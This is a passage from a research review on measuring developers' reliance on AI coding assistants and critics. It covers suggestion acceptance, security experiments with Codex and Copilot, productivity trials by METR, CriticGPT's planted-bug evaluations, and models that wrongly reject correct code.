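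A developer's recent acceptance rate was one of the best predictors of whether they would accept a suggestion. Accepted suggestions also tended to occur in projects where acceptance was already common. Accepted and rejected suggestions did not differ meaningfully in length or in similarity to the preceding code. The final model used 12 features, none of which described the content of the suggestion. It correctly predicted 92.2% of outcomes on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions.

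This does not mean that developers ignore quality. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether suggestions were correct, and length is a crude substitute. The most important feature was the editor version, which at this company tended to change along with the AI model's version, so part of the apparent effect of the setting may reflect better or worse suggestions. A developer's past acceptance could also reflect easier work, on which the assistant is more often right. Even so, a difference in acceptance between two teams is weak evidence that one is less careful.

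The company could use such a model to hide suggestions that developers would probably reject. Judging by the published error rates, developers accepted about 10% of the suggestions in the full test set. They accepted 85.8% of the suggestions that the model predicted they would accept. If the assistant showed only those suggestions and developers behaved as before, the acceptance rate would rise from about 10% to 86%. But developers would accept slightly less AI code, because the filter would also hide some suggestions they would have accepted.

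### Estimating the work a developer hands over

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, tried to measure reliance by asking how much work the AI had replaced. Their software records a developer's screen, clicks and keystrokes, and a language model turns the recording into a list of *n* steps. For each step in which the developer used AI, another language model, GPT-5.2, writes the steps an average person would have taken to get the same result without AI. Replacing the AI-assisted steps with these gives a longer, imaginary workflow of *m* steps. The score is the fraction of steps saved:

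**offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m**

Suppose a session has 10 steps, two of them with AI, and GPT-5.2 estimates that each of these would have taken five steps by hand. The imaginary workflow then has 8 + 10 = 18 steps, and the score is (18 − 10) ÷ 18, or 0.44.

To test the offloading score, the researchers hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group. The score averaged 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018).

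Retained AI code, measured as the fraction of code attributed to the AI, averaged 0.152 in the one-hour group and 0.052 in the four-hour group. The difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.072), but it was large and in the expected direction, and each group had only 20 people. The result is better evidence that retained code is a noisy measure than that it is unaffected by time pressure.

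A simpler measure in the study's appendix did differ between the groups. AI-assisted steps made up 16.4% of the average workflow in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group (p = 0.03). This measure still relies on a language model to identify the steps, but it doesn't require a simulated workflow, so it is unclear how much the simulation adds, at least for detecting time pressure.

The simulation is also the easiest part of the method to challenge, because nobody observed these developers working without AI. In the example above, if GPT-5.2 had estimated 10 manual steps for each AI-assisted step instead of five, the score would have risen from 0.44 to 0.64 even if the developer had done nothing differently. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of simulated steps at least moderately plausible, and the score stayed stable when the researchers used a different model. But a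 plausible step may not be the one this developer would have taken, and different models could make the same wrong assumptions. Comparing two groups is safer than interpreting one person's score, because an error that affects both groups equally should not create a difference between them.

Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They note that the imaginary workflow represents an average user even though developers vary widely in skill, that the software may miss steps or divide them unevenly, and that counting steps may not capture mental effort. They tested the score against only one cause of reliance, time pressure, in a small study limited to programming.

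The offloading score can measure reliance but not overreliance, because it does not account for whether the AI was right. The researchers therefore compared it with how well participants could answer questions about their own finished program. Across all participants, higher scores went with slightly poorer understanding (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded a cluster of about 30% of participants who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code. They chose this group after seeing the results, so the stronger figure needs confirmation in new data. Some of the excluded participants said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model.

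### When an agent delivers a whole change

A coding agent can edit several files and run commands before the developer responds, so there may be no single moment when the developer accepts a suggestion. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) instead checked which lines reached a commit, a set of changes that a developer saves to the project's history. Its September 2026 dataset holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers all chose to install a tool that records their sessions and tracks which lines the agent wrote.

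Of all the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. The figure is 65.4% if the denominator excludes lines that the agent itself later overwrote. But agents usually overwrote their own code because the user had objected and asked for something else, so excluding those lines removes many of the cases in which a user rejected the agent's work.

In sessions with Claude Code, the most widely used agent in the data, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, according to a language model's labels. A developer may therefore accept a change only after several rounds of criticism. A log of the final commit doesn't show whether this happened or the developer approved the first version unread.

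In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues say the agents may have produced more suitable code or users may have checked it less. Commits from the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code introduced more security warnings per line, which makes it harder to treat the higher share of kept lines as a sign of quality.

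The overall figure of 59.4% is probably higher than the true uptake, because the dataset excludes sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent wrote. The calculation also covers only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match cleanly to commits. The figure was 44.3% in the first release, in April 2026. The rise does not establish that developers became more accepting, because the number of sessions more than tripled between the releases and the mix of agents changed.

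Whole changes also complicate the wrong-advice adoption rate. Suppose an agent delivers 400 lines, two of them faulty, and the developer fixes one and commits the rest. The rate is 100% if the whole change counts as one output, because the developer adopted a wrong output, but 50% if each line counts separately, because the developer adopted one of two wrong lines. Either way, the developer kept 99.75% of the agent's lines. Researchers who study agents therefore need to state what they count as one output for their rates to be interpretable.

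Counting lines also misses much of what people use agents for. In 25% of sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent for other things, such as understanding existing code or finding bugs. A developer who wrote faulty code because they believed an agent's wrong explanation would have relied too heavily on the agent without accepting any of its code.

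## Task completion and the security of the finished code

A log of accepted suggestions doesn't record how good the finished program is, so researchers compare people who have an assistant with people who don't. They measure how many tasks people complete, how long they take and how secure their code is. The difference between the groups is the effect of having the assistant available, called the access effect.

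The access effect depends on the quality of the AI's code, how well people check it and what they would have written alone. If *w* is the share of tasks on which the AI is wrong, then:

**change in error rate = w × added error − (1 − w) × gain in accuracy where the AI is right**

People can complete more tasks with an assistant even if they never question what it writes. Suppose people working alone complete 60 of 100 tasks. An assistant is right on 80 of the 100, and people who have it submit whatever it writes, so they complete 80. People working alone complete 15 of the 20 tasks that the assistant gets wrong. People with the assistant complete none of those 20, so added error on them is 75 percentage points.

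### Four security tasks with and without Codex

In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 33 people worked with Codex and 14 without it. They wrote code to encrypt and decrypt text, sign a message, restrict access to files, add an entry to a database and format a number.

The researchers rated correctness and security separately, because code can do its job and still be easy to attack. In the encryption task, a correct solution worked on messages of any length. A secure one had no security mistakes, and a partially secure one had flawed padding or lacked authentication, the check that lets the recipient detect tampering. Solutions with a trivial cipher or an unsafe library counted as insecure. The researchers could not rate some answers, usually because they were blank or would not run without major changes.

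| Task | Secure, with AI | Secure, without AI | Insecure, with AI | Insecure, without AI | Not rated, with AI | Not rated, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt text (Python) | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) | 17 (52%) | 2 (14%) | 4 (12%) | 2 (14%) |
| Sign a message (Python) | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) | 0 | 0 | 12 (36%) | 2 (14%) |
| Add a database entry (JavaScript) | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) | 12 (36%) | 3 (21%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (29%) |
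| Format a number (C) | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) | 11 (33%) | 6 (43%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (14%) |

The remaining answers received intermediate ratings.

The largest difference was in encryption, where 52% of people with the assistant wrote insecure code, compared with 14% of people without it (p = 0.017). Some used substitution ciphers, which just swap each character for another. One participant received code that used a sound cipher and computed an authentication tag but did not return the tag. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary and submitted the code.

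In the signing task, participants had to use the ECDSA method, which normally needs a fresh random number for each signature. If an attacker can predict that number, they can work out the secret key. The most common mistake was using a library with unsafe randomness. One participant noticed that the assistant's code lacked an import statement and added it. The participant then wrote tests to check that the code worked and submitted it, but the tests did not cover security, so the unsafe library remained.

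Code written for the database task could be vulnerable to SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this with prepared statements, which keep commands and data separate, but the assistant often wrote code that put the user's text straight into the command.

On the C task, people with the assistant were significantly more likely to introduce integer overflows, where a number is too large for the space the program reserves for it, but the overall security of the groups' code did not differ much. The assistant often replied in JavaScript or Go instead of C, and many participants solved an easier version of the task, for example by leaving out the commas.

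### How strong the evidence is

With only 14 people in the comparison group, each person accounts for 7 percentage points. The signing result depends on three secure answers from that group and one from the other. Perry and colleagues report a p-value of 0.039 for this difference, but they used a chi-squared test, which is unreliable with such small numbers. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.07 on the published counts. For insecure encryption it gives about 0.02, so the evidence for that difference is stronger.

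The signing result also depends on how one treats the answers that the researchers could not rate, which made up 36% of answers with the assistant and 14% without it. Among the rest, 1 of 21 answers was secure with the assistant, and 3 of 12 were secure without it. The secure share is still lower with the assistant, but this comparison rests on even fewer people.

The published figures for SQL injection disagree. According to the paper's text, 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote vulnerable code (p = 0.041). The results table gives 21% for people without it, which is three people instead of one. With three, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the difference is weak evidence unless the 7% figure is correct.

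Perry and colleagues also used logistic regression to estimate the effect of access to the assistant on the odds of a secure answer, controlling for security classes, student status and years of programming. After they corrected for running several regressions, access had no significant effect on any single task. Encryption came closest, with a p-value of 0.018 against a threshold of 0.01. When they pooled all five tasks, access roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with a p-value of 0.056. The pooled data include several answers from each person, and someone who knows about security will tend to do well on more than one task, so the data contain less information than the same number of answers from different people would.

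The experiment is fair evidence that this assistant led people to write less secure encryption code, but weaker evidence of harm across the tasks. Most participants were students, and they worked under a time limit on code that nobody would use. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that professional developers may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test their code.

### Confidence, copying and edits

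After each task, participants rated how secure they thought their solution was. On every task, participants with the assistant gave higher ratings on average, even though their code was often less secure. Perry and colleagues conclude that an assistant may give inexperienced users a false sense of security.

Some of the more striking averages come from very few people. In the encryption task, people who wrote insecure code with the assistant rated their security 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.0 for the only two people who wrote insecure code without it. In the signing task, people with less secure answers rated their trust in the AI 3.53 on average, compared with 1.0 for the only person with the assistant who had a secure answer.

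The researchers also used copying as a proxy for trust. In the encryption task, people with no security experience copied 22.4% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 9.2% for people with security experience. In the database task, the figures were 25.3% and 6.7%. These results fit the idea that people who know less about security accept more of the assistant's output, but experience made little difference in the signing task (15.0% and 16.7%).

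Measuring copying, like measuring acceptance, misses some of the assistant's influence. In the C task, the log contained no direct copies. But when two of the researchers watched the screen recordings, they traced several mistakes to the assistant, including buffer overflows in the programs of 12% of the people who had the assistant.

To catch such cases, Perry and colleagues measured the edit distance between each submitted program and the most similar output the assistant had given that person. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, here adjusted for length. By this measure, 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits. Partially secure and insecure answers ranged from nearly unchanged to very different.

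This suggests that people rarely got secure code from the assistant without working on it, but it does not show that editing made the code secure. People who knew about security may have been more likely both to edit and to write secure code. A large edit distance can also mean that someone ignored the assistant and wrote the program alone. Seven of the 31 secure answers from people with the assistant came from the C task, where nobody copied anything directly.

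People also passed the assistant's mistakes back to it. About 62% of users wrote at least one prompt that closely resembled the assistant's previous output. Such prompts were common among the prompts that led people to accept code, but much less common when the final answer was secure. One participant in the signing task kept giving the assistant its own code and never questioned the library it used.

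### A different result in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found no clear loss of security. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, where small memory mistakes can create serious vulnerabilities. Half had an autocomplete assistant based on an earlier, less capable Codex model than the one Perry and colleagues used. All the students could use the internet.

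Three researchers spent 66 person-hours reading the code together, without knowing which group had written it. They counted a bug as severe if it belonged to one of the 25 most dangerous types on a standard list. They used a non-inferiority test, a method from medicine for checking that a treatment's side effects stay within an acceptable limit. The limit here was a severe-bug rate 10% higher than the comparison group's, so 11 severe bugs where the comparison group had 10. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that any such limit is a value judgement.

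Among functions that compiled, the test ruled out an increase of more than 10% in severe bugs per line with the assistant (p = 0.04). Among functions that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), although the average was 22% lower with the assistant. These results suggest that any increase per line was probably small in this setting, which is a more cautious claim than the researchers' conclusion that the assistant did not introduce new security risks.

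The result also depends on whether bugs are counted per line, per function or in total. Students with the assistant wrote more lines, which lowers the number of bugs per line if the extra lines are harmless. They had 2.21 severe bugs per function that compiled, compared with 2.09 for students without it. The total number of severe bugs differed much more, at 451 with the assistant and 290 without, mainly because the assisted students got 204 functions to compile and the others 139. An assistant can therefore increase the amount of vulnerable code while barely changing the number of bugs per function.

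The two experiments may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in their only C task, and their strongest result concerned encryption, which the shopping list did not involve. According to a summary by Mousavi and colleagues, GitHub Copilot improved security only on the more complex problems in a 25-participant experiment by Owura Asare and colleagues. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) likewise reports both improvements and risks across 24 studies of AI-generated code.

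### Insecure code without overreliance

A person might have made the same mistake alone, so a bug written by the AI is not enough to show overreliance. In Perry and colleagues' signing task, the researchers traced unsafe randomness to the AI for 48% of participants with an assistant. Another 15% made the mistake without the AI's involvement, for a total of 63%. Among participants without an assistant, 64% were rated "partially secure", which in this task meant that unsafe randomness was their only security mistake. The assistant was often the source of the mistake, but there is little sign that it made the mistake more common.

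The pattern is weaker in the database task. The researchers traced SQL injection vulnerabilities to the assistant for 30% of the people who had access to it. But according to the paper's table, the total share of people whose code had this vulnerability was only 15 percentage points higher with the assistant than without it. Some of the 30% would probably have written vulnerable code anyway.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced the origin of 564 vulnerabilities in the assisted students' programs and found that 36% came from the assistant's suggestions, used verbatim or with changes. Suggestions made up 34% of the code, so the assistant's code was about as vulnerable as the students' own.

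The researchers also simulated a programmer who accepts every suggestion. They let Codex write the whole program, asking it again only when a function did not compile, and checked five of the resulting programs by hand. These had 2.02 severe bugs per function that compiled, about the same as the students' code. Five programs are too few for a precise comparison, but they illustrate that even complete reliance adds few errors if people make about as many mistakes as the AI.

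The published data allow an estimate of the wrong-advice adoption rate for one type of bug, use after free, in which a program tries to use memory it has already released. Students introduced it by storing the address of an item's name instead of copying the name itself. The researchers list 24 assisted students whose finished code had this bug. Together, these students saw 230 suggestions that contained it and accepted 53, an adoption rate of 23%. One student saw 69 of the 230. The rate for all assisted students was probably lower, because the list leaves out those who rejected these suggestions and finished without the bug.

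For 17 of the 24 students, the bug first appeared in a suggestion. For the other seven, it first appeared in their own code, and the assistant later suggested it to five of them. Codex continues the text it receives, so it tends to repeat mistakes already in that text. This makes it hard to classify errors as the person's or the AI's.

### Professionals who finished more but missed the same protections

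Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied 44 professional developers recruited through a freelancing website. Each developer did two tasks in Java, one with GitHub Copilot and one without any AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to use OAuth, a system that lets an application read someone's Gmail without knowing their password. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot, so 22 people did each task with it and 22 without. They told all the developers that the code would be evaluated for both correctness and security.

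Everyone completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 minutes without it. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for experience (p = 0.007).

No program was fully secure in either condition. In the connection task, nobody verified the hostname, which means checking that the server's certificate belongs to the intended server. Nineteen people without Copilot and 18 with it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version. In the OAuth task, every program lacked several standard protections, including one against attackers who intercept the code that grants access. People using Copilot made slightly fewer mistakes of some types, but the differences were not significant.

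If researchers count every program that is not fully secure as an error, the error rate without help is already 100%, so help cannot raise it. People may have accepted insecure suggestions without checking them, or checked them and not known what was missing. Counting individual vulnerabilities could show a difference, but not in protections that everyone omitted.

The rise in completion still matters for security. Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs from 10 to 20, and all of them were insecure. A program that doesn't run can't expose anyone's email. If a company released every working program, it would have released twice as many insecure ones with Copilot, even though the share of insecure programs stayed the same.

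Few developers recognised the problem. In the connection task, three developers without Copilot and one with it said they had not solved the task securely. In the OAuth task, five without Copilot and two with it said the same. The direction matches Perry and colleagues' finding about overconfidence, but the effect of Copilot was not significant. Most developers without Copilot had no working OAuth code, so some may have said they had not solved the task securely only because they had not solved it.

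The developers rarely asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned it in their prompts, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot to review the OAuth code and received useful recommendations, but did not act on them. Ignoring this good advice led to the same insecure result as following bad advice would have.

Copilot could find some of the missing protections when asked. Mousavi and colleagues added a request to 38 saved conversations, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 problems with the protocol version and 42% of the missing hostname checks. It gave good advice about storing OAuth secrets but did not mention several other missing protections. The security of the finished code therefore depended partly on what people asked for, which a count of accepted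 suggestions would not measure. People who ask for a review may also fail to notice what the AI misses.

### Time saved and time lost

Time is another measure of the access effect. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features reduced the time they spent on it by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. The best-known trial of developers working on their own projects had the opposite result.

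Becker, Rush and colleagues ran that trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial covered 246 tasks, and the developers reported their own times.

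Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own predictions, and the 19% figure corrects for this. Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%.

This is the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than of using it. Developers could choose to work without AI, and did so in 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks whose screen recordings the researchers examined.

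The slowdown does not mean that the developers followed bad advice, since a developer who reads a bad suggestion, rejects it and writes the code alone also loses time. Studies in this field would not usually count that as overreliance. The developers accepted less than 44% of the AI's code, most said they made major changes to clean it up, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning its output. Other developers usually reviewed the finished work, and Becker and colleagues found its quality similar in both conditions.

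The developers may instead have relied too much on AI when choosing how to work. They kept believing that AI was saving them time, and the researchers think this optimism contributed to the slowdown. But some also said that AI made the work take less effort, so using it may have been reasonable even if the work took longer. The experiment measured time but not what the developers wanted from the tool, so it cannot show whether they relied on it too much.

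Researchers often measure productivity by counting lines of code, commits or completed tasks, and such studies have found increases of 14% to 51% with AI. Becker and colleagues point out that these counts can rise without more useful work, because AI may write longer code or developers may divide a change into smaller pieces. In their own trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, even though they took longer than without it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that engineers without AI would have built less or built something different, so the time they would have needed to reproduce everything they made with AI overstates what they gained.

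The tools have improved since that trial. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The raw results pointed towards a speedup but were also consistent with no effect. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

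METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. All this removed people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Tasks have also become harder to time, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs.

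The same difficulty affects studies of overreliance, because added error depends on how often people fail without the AI. If developers refuse to work without it, or withhold the tasks they find hardest alone, the measured error rate without AI will probably be too low and added error too high. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks that the researchers choose. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but the people who agree to do them without AI may still be unusual.

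## Bugs caught by critics and by the people they help

Researchers who study critics can give every participant the same faulty programs, which is rarely possible in studies of coding assistants. They take a program with a known bug and record whether people find the bug alone, whether a critic finds it, and whether people find it with the critic's help. McAleese and colleagues made this comparison with CriticGPT. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on known bugs, but without human reviewers.

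### Planting bugs in model-written code

McAleese and colleagues took questions and answers from the data OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT. They kept answers that were at least half Python and extracted the largest block of code from each. Contractors then added a bug to the code. In the paper's illustration, a function correctly returns *n* separate empty lists. A small edit makes it return the same list *n* times, so anything a program adds to one list appears in all of them.

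The contractors also ran a critic on each altered program and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find. The rule also makes the later comparison with people more convincing, because it selects bugs that an AI sometimes misses.

Unaltered answers would have been harder to use because many contain no serious bug, and raters may not notice when a critique misses one. Raters may also be unable to check a critique's obscure claims. A planted bug gives them something definite to look for. In the researchers' automated tests, critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, even at finding errors that ChatGPT had made by itself.

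The second test set consisted of such natural errors, each found by an earlier rater. They are more typical of a model's mistakes but also easier for people to spot, and they were less severe on average than the planted ones. Neither set contains natural bugs that the earlier rater missed, which are the ones a critic could help with most.

CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs, and it learned to leave out types of error that were rare among them. Partly for this reason, before the researchers added a search step, it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on natural errors. A critic that scores high on planted bugs is therefore not necessarily as good at finding a model's own mistakes.

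### How raters scored the critiques

The raters' form described the known bug and then asked several questions, each with a scale from 1 to 7 on which 4 meant "I'm unsure". Four of them matter here:

| Measure | Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug inclusion | Did the critique point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Comprehensiveness | Did the critique miss any clear and severe problem? | Missed problems | Mentioned all problems |
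| Nitpicks | Does the critique contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Hallucinated bugs | Does the critique contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |

A critique can score well on bug inclusion and badly on comprehensiveness if it names the planted bug but misses another serious one. The researchers mainly compared scores within each group of four critiques, because raters were more consistent about which critique was better than about the exact score. A critique that scores 2 for comprehensiveness beats one in the same group that scores 1, even if the rater thought both had missed serious problems.

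Only bug inclusion has a ground truth that the researchers fixed in advance, and raters agreed about it significantly more often than about the other measures. Another contractor judges whether a reported bug is hallucinated, and may dismiss a real but obscure bug or believe a convincing false one. More experienced contractors reviewed a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks, but they could make the same mistakes.

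### People alone, the critic alone, and both together

CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT prompted to write critiques both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did alone. The paper shows these catch rates in a chart without printing the values. McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why people did worse. They think the main reason was that people made fewer comments, followed by contractors sometimes lacking specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then by some bugs being hard to spot.

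If short reviews were the main reason, part of the gap reflects how long people looked rather than what they could find. The researchers also expect that some people could outperform the models. They compared the models with the contractors who produced OpenAI's training data, who are the relevant group for improving that data but don't represent the best human reviewers.

Contractors wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques when the form already contained CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. With this help, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. Their critiques contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than the critiques people wrote without help.

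OpenAI's announcement correctly described the teams' critiques as more comprehensive than those of people alone, with fewer hallucinated bugs than those of the model alone, but these claims use different baselines. The relevant baseline for overreliance is people alone, and compared with them, people helped by the critic reported more real bugs and also more false ones.

### Trading false claims for bugs

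A critic that makes more claims will usually catch more bugs and also report more that do not exist. Two measures describe this trade-off. Recall is the share of real bugs that a critique reports, and precision is the share of its claims that are true:

**recall = real bugs reported ÷ real bugs present**

**precision = true claims ÷ all claims made**

Suppose a set of programs contains 20 real bugs, and each true claim identifies a different one.

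| | Claims | True | False | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic that writes little | 10 | 8 | 2 | 40% | 80% |
| Critic that writes a lot | 30 | 15 | 15 | 75% | 50% |
| Same long critiques after a rater has edited them | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% | 70% |

McAleese and colleagues built a search method that chooses how far to go in either direction without retraining the critic. CriticGPT writes each comment as a quotation from the code followed by a remark. The search inserts the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to comment on something. It generates four continuations and keeps the two that score best with the reward model, the model trained to predict raters' judgements. It then opens a new quotation in each of the two and repeats the process. After four rounds it has produced 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and it selects the one with the highest total:

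**total = reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages**

For example, the reward model might give a critique with two comments a score of 1.0 and one with five comments 0.7. The search selects the shorter critique if there is no bonus, but a bonus of 0.15 per comment raises the totals to 1.3 and 1.45, so it selects the longer one. The researchers tried four bonuses, which produced critiques averaging two to five comments, and used the setting averaging four for their main results.

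As the bonus rose, CriticGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but also contained more false claims and nitpicks. On the natural errors, teams of a contractor and CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off than the model alone. The last row of the example shows how this could happen. A critic limited to 20 claims might report 12 real bugs and 8 false ones. A rater who starts with 30 claims and deletes mostly false ones can end up with 20 that include more real bugs and fewer false ones.

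McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance produces the best training data. For working developers, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put precision first. They built OpenAI's later code reviewer and write that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment. Their concern is that developers will stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want comments for which this value is as high as possible:

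**value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

If a real bug would take up 30 minutes later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, a comment saves time on average only when it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. The formula assumes that developers spend the same time checking every comment. If someone follows comments without checking them, a false alarm could waste much more than 10 minutes, because it could lead them to change working code.

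The trade-off also depends on what the reviewer has access to. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 model access to the whole code repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. CriticGPT saw only one question and one usually short answer, and it could not run code.

### Hallucinated bugs that stay in the critique

A rater who leaves a critic's hallucinated bug in the final critique has adopted wrong advice. This is the closest match in a critic study to a developer keeping faulty code from an assistant. In the worked example, the rater kept 6 of the critic's 15 false claims, so the wrong-advice adoption rate was 40%. The rater also made the opposite mistake once, deleting one of the critic's 15 true claims.

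The published CriticGPT results do not allow this calculation. McAleese and colleagues counted how often contractors kept, edited or deleted comments, but they did not count true and false comments separately. They also asked only whether a critique contained at least one hallucinated bug, so their measure can miss partial corrections. Suppose five critiques contain two false claims each and another five contain one each. If raters delete one false claim from each of the first five, they remove a third of the 15 false claims, yet all ten critiques still contain a hallucinated bug.

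Teams of contractors and CriticGPT reported hallucinated bugs and nitpicks more often than contractors working alone. The contractors in these teams rarely added their own comments to CriticGPT's, so most of the extra false claims probably came from CriticGPT. This is fair evidence of some overreliance, but it does not establish how large the effect was. Contractors working alone also wrote shorter critiques, which have less room for error.

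An example in the paper's appendix shows how hard it can be to sort true comments from false ones. CriticGPT reviewed encryption code that a participant had written in the experiment by Perry and colleagues. The code computed an authentication tag but did not use it, and CriticGPT correctly pointed out that this left the program unable to detect tampering. It also flagged the name under which the program imported its encryption library. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments describes a hallucinated bug. They do not say which, but it is probably the comment about the name. The two comments sound equally certain, and a rater who did not know the library would have to look it up to find out which was true.

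### Good code that a critic rejects

Both CriticGPT test sets contain only programs with known bugs, so they cannot be used to measure how often a critic leads people to lower their rating of a correct program.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to "flawless" answers only 6% of the time. CriticGPT may have picked out the answers with real faults, raters may have believed false complaints, or both. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the answers had no independent ground truth.

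Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks from three public benchmarks, pairing a correct solution to each task with a buggy one. For each judgment, a model read a task and one solution and decided, without running the code, whether it met the requirement. No person saw the models' answers, so the study measures the quality of the advice, not whether people would follow it.

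Each model worked with three kinds of instruction. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no. The table compares the shortest and longest instructions on HumanEval, a benchmark of small Python functions:

| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted, verdict only | Buggy code accepted, with explanation and fix |
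|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

When asked for more, every model on this benchmark let fewer bugs through but rejected more correct code. GPT-4o caught the 4 buggy solutions it had previously missed, but the number of correct solutions it rejected rose from 43 to 120.

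Suppose a rater reviews 100 programs, 80 of them correct, and always follows GPT-4o. At the rates in the table, the shortest instruction would lead the rater to reject about 21 correct programs and nearly all 20 buggy ones. The longest would lead the rater to reject about 59 correct programs and all 20 buggy ones, so about three out of four rejections would be wrong. The longest instruction would still rank first in a test that used only the 20 buggy programs.

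The explanations suggest that many of these false complaints would take work to dismiss. Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48.2% were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example that would prove it. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were much rarer. A rater can ignore a remark about style at a glance, but has to trace the program to see that a claim about its logic is false.

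Models can also reject buggy code for the wrong reason. On HumanEval, when GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation described the right symptom, such as a wrong output, in 98.2% of cases but identified the right type of bug in only 59.1%. A study that scores only the verdict would count all of these as successes. (GPT-4o also did the matching, so the figures depend partly on its own reading of the explanations.)

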